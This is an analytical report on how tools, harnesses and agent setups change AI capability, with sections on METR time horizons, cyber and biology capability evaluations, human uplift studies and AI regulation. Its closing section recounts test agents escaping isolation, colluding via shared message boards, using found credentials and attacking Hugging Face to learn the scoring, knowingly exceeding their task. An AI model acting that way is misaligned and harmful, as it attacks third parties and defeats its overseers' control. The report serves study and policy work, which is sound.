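A result of 5 means that the tool raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they often had only a lower bound. If a small model with a tool beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

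Toolformer, an early tool-using model with 6.7 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tools was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 20. On another set of factual questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with about 7 times its compute, so the gain was above 7. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could call a translation system, so the gain was 1. Teaching the model to use its tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

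The estimates for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to answer questions with a web browser, are harder to interpret. Davidson and colleagues put one gain at about 13, because training on eight times as many demonstrations of people browsing helped more than replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with one of 175 billion. But all the models in that comparison had the browser, so the figure measures the benefit of the extra demonstrations. The other estimate, above 220, comes from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Turning a 760-million-parameter model into WebGPT improved results more than replacing it with the largest GPT-3, which took 220 times the compute. That version of WebGPT also wrote several answers and submitted the one that a second model rated highest, so the improvement can't be attributed to the browser alone.

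These estimates describe models from 2021 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to how much current models gain from tools. A figure such as "worth 20 times the compute" is also easy to misread as a general gain. A calculator helps with arithmetic and almost nothing else, whereas a model trained with 20 times the compute would probably also translate, summarize and program better. Even for Toolformer alone, the figure ranges from no gain to more than 20 times the compute, depending on the test.

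A high figure can also mean that extra compute barely helps the bare model, as Davidson and colleagues warn. In the formula above, if *r* were stuck at 0.3, even a bare model that always wrote a perfect procedure would score only 0.3. No amount of compute would bring it to an equipped score of 0.5, so the compute-equivalent gain would be infinite. The gain is also infinite when a search engine returns today's news, because no amount of compute could give the bare model that information. The measure is therefore not useful for the gains that tools most clearly supply.

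Compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement, works better for elicited gains than for supplied ones, but it doesn't show which kind a gain is. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 9 on grade-school mathematics from prompting a model to reason step by step, which adds nothing from outside, but giving the model a calculator could produce the same figure. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in data from more recent models, and they decline to extrapolate any of their estimates to larger models.

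They give no estimate for many agents, because a bare model can't browse the web or run an experiment and so has no score to compare against. They suggest comparing agents with one another instead. Agents can also be compared with people, as METR's time horizon does.

### Predicting scores with tools from scores without them

Some benchmarks have both bare and equipped scores, which allows a direct test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a straight line fitted to the scores of three Claude models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5) predicts the equipped scores of three other models from their bare scores. All figures are percentages.

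| Model | Bare score | Predicted with tools | Actual with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 52.5 | 60.0 |

Two of the predictions are within 2 points, but the third is 7.5 points too low, an error nearly as large as the gain the line predicts. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the companies used different tools. A forecaster would also have to deal with differences in tools, though, since nobody knows which ones next year's models will have.

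Bare scores can fail to predict even the ranking of equipped models, which should be easier to predict than their scores. Among the six main models that Tong and colleagues tested, the model with the higher score in prose had the lower score with executed code in 7 of 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance.

Better-chosen tests can predict more. In *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, a paper from the AI conference AAAI-26, Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried to predict which of six training setups would lead to the best tool use, based on tests that a model can take before it has learned to call tools. The setups combined two schedules for the learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) with three methods of filtering the training text.

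They started with 42 benchmarks and gave more weight to those whose scores correlated with tool use across 34 publicly tested models and responded more to a change in the training data than to random differences between runs. Across the public models, tests of reasoning and problem solving were the best predictors of tool use. Many of these tests are too hard for a half-trained model, so the six they examined as early signals were mostly multiple-choice questions on reading, inference and general knowledge.

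The researchers scored all six setups at four points during training. They then taught the finished models to call functions and measured how well the models used tools on two benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows how many of the 15 pairs of setups the early scores put in the wrong order.

| Basis of the prediction | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted tests, earliest checkpoint | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |
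| Weighted tests, last checkpoint | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Unweighted average of the tests | 6 and 8 | 5 and 5 |
| How well the model predicts text | 6 and 10 | 8 and 9 |
| Extrapolated scaling law | 10 and 8 | 10 and 11 |

The early predictions were better than the number of misplaced pairs suggests, because in each case three of those pairs were setups with identical scores that differed only in their learning-rate schedule.

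This is good evidence that scores without tools contain information about later tool use, but the task was narrow. The setups shared an architecture, and the best and worst differed by only 2 to 3.5 points on the main tool-use test for each model size. The method ranks the setups but doesn't predict their scores. It also can't predict what happens when developers change the tools or train models differently.

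Changes in training may already have caused the trends for bare models and equipped systems to diverge. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working without tools. However, it has only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a speedup.

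### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures equipped systems directly. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

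$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. With a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7, both invented, an agent would succeed on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent takes, since an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

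The people generally have the same instructions and resources as the agents. Someone with a computer would solve a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle by writing a program, so the puzzle would count as a task of a few minutes however many moves it took. The horizon therefore mostly tracks the formula's *q*, the ability to find a procedure that works. But METR doesn't run the same tasks without tools, so we can't tell from a horizon how much of an agent's success the tools elicited and how much they supplied.

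METR (2026) describes the original trend, published in March 2025, as a doubling of the horizon about every 7 months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* a doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 10-fold at the later one.

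Forecasts from this trend have done fairly well so far. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January prediction, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Cotra extended a trend in equipped systems, so she did not have to estimate how much tools add to a bare model.

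### How much the harness matters

Each time horizon measures a model in a particular harness. METR's usual harnesses are fairly simple. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again. Before each action, Triframe uses one copy of the model to give advice, others to propose actions and still others to rate the proposals. Many people expected commercial harnesses, which companies have tuned for programming, to produce longer horizons.

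In February 2026, METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. It recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results to judge whether luck could explain a difference. Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which favors neither. Codex had a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its horizon.

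The commercial harnesses had some disadvantages. They suit work in which a person checks in from time to time, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present. METR also ran GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI trained for Codex, though the test's author doubts that this version would have more than doubled the horizon. The results fit the coding studies that found small differences between working harnesses. The agents could act on a computer in all four harnesses, so the results don't show that tools matter little.

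A forecast of the pace can be accurate even if the harness effect is large. If a better harness doubled every model's horizon, each milestone would arrive one doubling time earlier, or 3.6 months at the current rate, but the doubling time would stay the same. The forecast pace would be wrong only if the harness contributed more to some generations of models than to others. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR used a single harness for most of the early measurements, with slight modifications for OpenAI's o1 models. It now picks a harness for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. Some of the recent growth could therefore come from better matching of harnesses to models, but the February test suggests that this share is small.

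### What would have to stay constant

At the November pace, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in about a year. That projection depends on several things besides the models.

Forecasting from time horizons requires each doubling of task length to mean about the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length, which is reassuring for recent models, but few of the tasks were long enough to test whether this continues. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed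 people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats those times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but this possibility is untested.

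For a forecast to hold, the work also has to resemble the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, he calculates, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios combine the error in converting an index into a horizon with the difference between tidy tests and real work, so they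 don't show how large either one is.

Forecasting equipped systems from trends in bare models also requires that tools improve steadily or matter little. METR (2026) notes that horizons for tasks that require looking at a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. A program that described the screen accurately could suddenly lengthen those horizons, even if the model's planning did not improve. The trend for software gives no indication of when that might happen.

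Finally, extrapolating the trend assumes a steady pace of research, which seems to have changed already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI systems doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case. If the conclusion is right, equipped systems are now helping to speed up their own improvement, and a forecast with a fixed doubling time of 3.6 months could be too slow.

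## Testing for dangerous capability with and without tools

Safety evaluators test whether an existing model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and companies and governments use the results to decide on safeguards. Evaluators usually give the model tools because an attacker would do the same.

If evaluators withhold a tool that attackers have, a dangerous model may perform poorly on the test and appear safe. If they provide a powerful tool and credit the model with everything the two achieve together, the resulting safeguards may cover only the model, while the tool remains available for use with other models.

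### Capabilities that a test can hide

Security analysts often have to work out what a program does without its source code. They use a decompiler, which turns the finished program back into roughly readable code. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a decompiler and scored their explanations of two small programs from 0 to 7.

At first, the models had to request parts of each program through 61 commands. The researchers then removed the commands and put all the decompiled code in the prompt. On one program, the open model Gemma 4's score rose from 3.2 points to 6.8, about the same as the ten most efficient of 48 human analysts, who averaged 6.7. The six open models gained an average of 2.7 points on that program and 1.4 on the other. The three closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed no significant change.

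Gemma's gain was mostly elicited, because it could have requested the same code with the commands. It could understand the code but was bad at collecting it. Some models collected very little. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful calls and then wrote a report with little or no evidence.

The decompiler itself also contributed. The models showed no significant overall improvement on either program when the prompt instead contained a disassembly, a lower-level listing of the processor's instructions. However, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3 did worse on the second program with one decompiler's full output than with the commands. Evaluators may therefore need to try several setups before concluding that a model lacks a capability.

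Limiting computation can also hide a capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their time horizons in cybersecurity. With that limit, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The limit keeps results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what leading models can do. Some of AISI's other tests are too easy, because the simulated networks on which it tests complete attacks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

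### A tool layer for attacking simulated networks

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of how much a tool contributes to an attack. The tool, also called Incalmo, is software that sits between a language model and a network. The model chooses from five general tasks, such as scanning the network or copying data out of it, and conventional programs carry them out. Incalmo also records what the attack has found and can suggest routes to a target.

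The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, all with known weaknesses. An attack counted as a success if it reached at least one target in any of five attempts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on all 40 networks and made the other comparisons on 10 of them.

| Model | Tools | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo | 37 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary command line | 3 of 40 |
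| Smaller models | Incalmo | 9 of 10 |
| Larger models | Ordinary command line | 2 of 10 |
| All ten models | Incalmo with 19 low-level actions instead of the five tasks | 0 of 10 |

Smaller models with Incalmo did far better than larger ones without it, which suggests that the tool supplied most of the capability. But even the smaller models were capable commercial systems, such as Claude Haiku 3.5. Singer and colleagues also tried open models and got no meaningful results. Success therefore depended on both the tool and the model, though many commercial models could do the model's part.

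A tool-only baseline would show how much planning the model had to do. Caldera, a rule-based attack program with no language model, largely failed on these networks and often attacked its own computer. But Caldera is a different tool, so its failure doesn't show that Incalmo needs a language model. A better baseline would be a simple program that always follows Incalmo's suggestions.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to plan the attack and also carry out the steps that Incalmo's programs normally perform, and it failed on all three networks. When it took over only one kind of step, it could still succeed on all three, depending on the kind. As in the long puzzles, a model may be able to do many of the steps but fail to complete the whole sequence.

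The scores may also overstate how well Incalmo would work elsewhere. Anthropic, which took part in the research, notes that the team built some of the tools with these test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones.

Later models needed Incalmo less. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes an Anthropic announcement that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. It succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, but made no meaningful progress without Incalmo on 5 of the 9 networks in that round of tests.

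Sonnet 3.5 gave up early on the Equifax simulation without Incalmo but completed it with Incalmo. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the older model could already plan the attack but lacked the technical knowledge to carry it out. However, Incalmo's five tasks correspond to the usual stages of an attack, so the list may have provided part of the plan.

### Biology and chemistry software

In biology and chemistry, specialist software already does much of the difficult work. In 2023, the research systems ChemCrow and Coscientist connected GPT-4 to chemistry programs and automated laboratory equipment. More recent evaluations have focused on biology, where programs can predict a protein's shape or propose new proteins.

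*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) provides the tool-only baseline that the Incalmo experiments lack. Its benchmark has 76 protein-design tasks and 17 tools. A program that calls the tools in a preset way, with no language model, scores 54.5 on the leaderboard of the Romero Lab at Duke University. Agents running DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5 score higher, but below a human expert's 61.7.

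A fixed program that uses the tools can thus get most of the best agent's score. But an expert had to write that program, whereas the agents chose the tools themselves. An agent that only matched the program would still be useful to someone who couldn't have written it. Written guidance helped the agents choose tools more like the expert did, but it didn't make them check their designs more thoroughly.

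Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested separately whether models could choose biological tools and whether they could operate them. Many of the seven models scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate two specialist programs, though most did so inconsistently, and many failures came from mishandled data. Adding biological detail to the prompt didn't reliably help. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* likewise found that models could identify protein-design tools and sometimes run them, but planned inconsistently.

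Refusals make these results harder to interpret. Three of the six models in that evaluation refused every task, and the closed models that Lee and colleagues tested often refused too. A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards rather than its ability, so evaluators who count refusals as failures may miss a capability that someone could use after getting around the safeguards.

Agents can also do well on tasks that require more than one kind of expertise. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks that combine biology with programming, and every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. The agents did best where published knowledge and well-documented procedures were enough, and worse on a task that required new reasoning. Part of their advantage may come from combining skills in both fields, since few people are expert in both.

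### Making an expert tool usable

A model can also contribute by letting people use a tool that was too difficult for them. Suppose a program calculates whether a wooden deck will support a given weight, but needs a file that describes every beam and joint in a technical format. An engineer can write the file, but most homeowners can't. A language model could ask a homeowner for the measurements, write the file, run the program and explain the result.

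The model let more people use the program. The program did all of the structural calculation, so the model didn't have a hidden ability to do it. Nor did the model make the program more powerful, since the engineer could already get the same answer.

Evaluators who ask only whether a capability was elicited or supplied can easily overlook a user's access to the tool. In the deck example, a much weaker model might also fill in the file correctly, so the program supplied the capability. But the homeowner couldn't have used the program without some model. A model may therefore add risk even when a tool does the technical work.

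A model's ability to run a dangerous program matters most when the program is freely available but hard to use. The skill needed to run it may then be the main barrier, and the model can lower that barrier. If the program is secret, a model that could run it adds little risk until the program leaks.

### A person with the tool, with and without the model

To measure the risk that a model adds, researchers should compare people who have the tool with similar people who have both the tool and the model. If *v* is the share of people who succeed, the model adds

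$$v(\text{person, tool, model})-v(\text{person, tool})$$

The answer depends on who the people are, as these invented figures show:

| Group | People | Succeed with tool | Succeed with tool and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100 | 80% | 82% |
| Novices | 10,000 | 5% | 30% |

The model adds 2 successes among the experts and 2,500 among the novices. Researchers who studied only experts would conclude that the model makes almost no difference.

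Testing a model with and without a tool measures what the tool adds to the model. Testing an agent by itself doesn't measure what people could do with its help. As *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out, benchmarks don't show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model or apply it during long, complicated work.

A tool can still be dangerous when this comparison shows that the model adds nothing to it. The results can also understate the risk if researchers compare each new model with people who already have the previous one, because each increase may look small even as the total risk becomes large. Researchers could measure the total increase by also keeping an older baseline, such as people with the tool but no language model.

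### What human studies have found

The study closest to this design is about understanding programs rather than attacking them. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 experts, each analyzing the two programs that Doria and colleagues later gave to AI models. Everyone had a decompiler for both programs. For one program, chosen at random, they also had language-model features that could, for example, summarize a function or give its variables meaningful names.

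With these features, the novices' comprehension rate (their understanding score divided by the time they took) rose by about 98% and matched the experts' rate. The experts gained little, and false suggestions about security flaws sometimes misled them. This is good evidence that a model can make an expert tool easier to use. But Basque and colleagues mainly recruited people with relevant experience, so the novices were not complete beginners. And because the rate combines speed and understanding, the result doesn't show that novices solved problems they would otherwise have failed.

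Other studies compare people with and without AI but don't focus on a particular expert tool. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A human study can therefore also understate what a model makes possible if the participants don't yet know how to use it well.

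In cybersecurity, a randomized trial that AISI commissioned found much less benefit. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people a set of challenges and let half of them use AI. AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether they completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Novices benefited most on the first questions, so the models may mainly have helped them get started. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the trial measured the models together with their safeguards.

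The trial ended in January 2026, and its result soon went out of date. In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had tried the same challenges with Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The person in charge gave simple instructions without any meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, almost nobody had completed the harder attacks, even with AI and eight hours to work.

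The newer models also ran in a harness that could execute commands, and the person no longer did most of the work, so Sperisen and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness. Running the 2025 models in Claude Code would help separate the two. The combined result matters more for judging the risk to an unpatched network, though, because a novice can install the new model and the harness together.

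## Regulating the model or the whole system

A novice who attacks a network with AI may rely on one company's model, another's harness and a third party's tools. Lawmakers have to decide whether to place the main duties for keeping this combination safe on the model's developer or on whoever assembles the system and puts it to use.

### The case for regulating models

Few organizations can train a leading model, but almost anyone can connect tools to one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, while the extra training for a new tool or method typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A regulator can inspect a handful of developers but not everyone who might write a harness. Because the same model can run a tutoring app, a coding agent or an attack on a network, a safeguard in the model may also cover uses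 nobody has thought of yet.

The number of developers may not stay small. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that its duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but they also warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the training compute above which the law presumes a model is covered.

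The bigger weakness of this approach is that a tool may supply the dangerous capability. With Incalmo, smaller models attacked simulated networks far more successfully than larger models did without it. A rule covering only the larger models would have missed the more dangerous combination of a smaller model and Incalmo.

### The case for regulating systems

A model that can only answer questions in a chat window can do less harm than the same model with a company's passwords and nobody watching. Whoever assembles the system chooses its tools, access and supervision, and the model's developer may never learn what they chose. Strict rules for the model would also restrict a tutoring app built on it that has no access to anything dangerous.

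A Chinese court took a similar view in a case about the chat application AlienChat. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* that the court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts of their application had elicited the behavior. The model must have been able to produce the material, so the court held the developers responsible for eliciting a capability that others had created.

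Regulating the whole system works less well against people who intend harm, because they can assemble a system in private and ignore the rules. The law can punish them afterwards, but preventing the attack may depend on safeguards in the model. Changing the system can also leave a problem in the model's weights. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in its training, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the model may still have contained the data.

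### How European rules divide the duties

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. According to *Recital 97*, an explanatory note in the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The rules for models still apply after that. An AI agent usually contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the European Commission considers agents subject to both sets of rules.

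Sun and colleagues reviewed academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that existing definitions don't clearly separate the model from the system. They propose defining the model as its architecture and trained weights, and the system as the model plus everything around it. Under these definitions, training a model to use a search engine would change the model, while describing the search engine in its prompt would change only the system. The legal boundary therefore wouldn't match the difference between elicited and supplied capability, since the search engine supplies the same facts either way.

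The code of practice applies to models "and not AI systems", but it still requires developers to consider tools. Signatories must take into account the software that others may build the model into, as far as they can reasonably foresee it. When they test for dangerous capabilities, their methods must elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the methods of the attackers they are concerned about. The tests must also match the harnesses and tools that signatories expect people to use with the model, including those they know people already use with similar models.

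The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' testing practices with this requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic reported flexible token limits for cybersecurity tasks and results from five attempts on some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

The code sorts risks into tiers based mainly on what the model can do. To choose the right tier, developers who test a model with tools also need a no-tool baseline and a tool-only baseline.

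### A safety buffer for later tools

Even a thorough test can use only the tools that exist at the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a *safety buffer*, which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the one considered dangerous. The code of practice similarly requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements and for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do.

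The right size for the buffer depends on whether future tools will elicit or supply capability. Suppose regulators consider an equipped system dangerous if it succeeds in at least 50% of simulated attacks. With today's tools, a new model succeeds in 30%, and an older model, whose weights anyone can download, succeeds in 10%. The table shows two possible effects of a tool that appears next year. All the figures are invented.

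| Next year's tool | New model now | New model next year | Older model now | Older model next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicits capability | 30% | 55% | 10% | 15% |
| Supplies capability | 30% | 55% | 10% | 52% |

The new model gains 25 points whether the tool elicits capability or supplies it. A buffer of 25 points would lower the threshold from 50% to 25%, so the new model would need safeguards now. Those safeguards are valuable if the tool elicits capability, because an attacker who can't use the new model has to use the older one, which succeeds in only 15% of attacks. They are less valuable if the tool supplies capability, because the older model then succeeds in 52% of attacks.

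To include the older model, regulators would have to lower the threshold to 10%. That would cover many harmless models and come too late for weights that people have already downloaded. Controlling access to the tool would achieve more. Safeguards on models could help against a capability that the tool supplies only if developers still controlled every model able to operate it.

Developers can reduce the buffer needed for elicited gains by testing models more thoroughly. If they find a harness that raises the new model to 45%, only 10 points of the expected gain remain, and the threshold can rise to 40%. The new model would still need safeguards, but a weaker model that reached only 30% in equally thorough tests would not. Joint gains are harder to allow for because they depend on how well a particular model will use a tool that nobody has built yet.

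Two early company policies accounted for improvements in tools mainly by repeating tests. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress and every sixfold increase in effective compute, and planned early-warning tests that would leave a buffer between rounds. Both companies have since revised these policies. Repeated tests are useful only while the developer can act on the results, and it mostly can't after releasing the weights.

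### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Their test, ExploitGym, consists of tasks in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Many agents given apparently impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

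OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal repository, and they discovered ways to leave messages there and reach the internet through it. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials online and shared them. Over the next few days, agents also exploited previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

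METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data, but wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had obtained it.

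The model contributed both skill and a tendency to break rules. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. The 95% figure doesn't by itself show that the internal model was more likely to attack than Sol, because it depends on how many agents OpenAI ran on each model. Running both models under the same conditions would be a better test, but METR had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

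OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and that number mattered even without cooperation. If, for illustration, each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of finding usable credentials, the chance that at least one of 1,000 agents working separately succeeded would be 63%. Pass@k measures the same effect. Without communication, though, only an agent that found the credentials could have used them.

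The message board let agents build on each other's discoveries. When one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active agents on the board that had joined the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the answer is scored, but some agents left behind scripts that sent information about the scoring to the others. METR cautions that it relied heavily on AI to analyze the records, and that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

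Whether the board elicited or supplied capability depends on whether we treat a single agent or the whole group as the system. The board supplied a single agent with information that the agent didn't have. For the group, it was more like a shared notes file, although some of the notes contained information from the internet.

The repository connected the agents to one another and to the internet, and the credentials and software flaws let them into Hugging Face. If the repository had been unable to reach the internet, the agents could not have carried out the attack in the way they did, even if they had still tried to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks by GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure the models' full ability. METR thinks such filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

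However, restricting access did not work reliably. OpenAI rebuilt the repository in early July after the agents' activity caused an outage, which also erased an earlier message board. By July 8, agents had created another board and regained internet access. With a model this persistent, blocking one route may only lead the agents to look for another.

If any one of these four factors had been missing, the attack might not have happened, so dividing the blame into percentages would be arbitrary. The European code of practice includes all four among its possible sources of risk. It lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, the ability to run many copies in parallel, interactions between models, and access to tools and computing power.

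But the code might not have applied to the main model in this incident. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Recital 100* excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Rules that depend on a model's release can therefore fail to cover a dangerous system that its developer runs only for internal tests.

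On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of endangering the public, and so creating a public nuisance, by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The claim doesn't depend on the models being released. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them.

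California's complaint against OpenAI covers both the models and the system around them. It alleges that OpenAI developed models that cheat, deceive monitors and attack third parties. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also accuses the company of failing to monitor its experiments adequately. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

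The court may not have to choose between regulating the model and regulating the whole system, because OpenAI trained the models, set up the test and ran the agents. The choice would be harder to avoid if one company had trained the models, another had written the harness and a third had given the agents access to its network.
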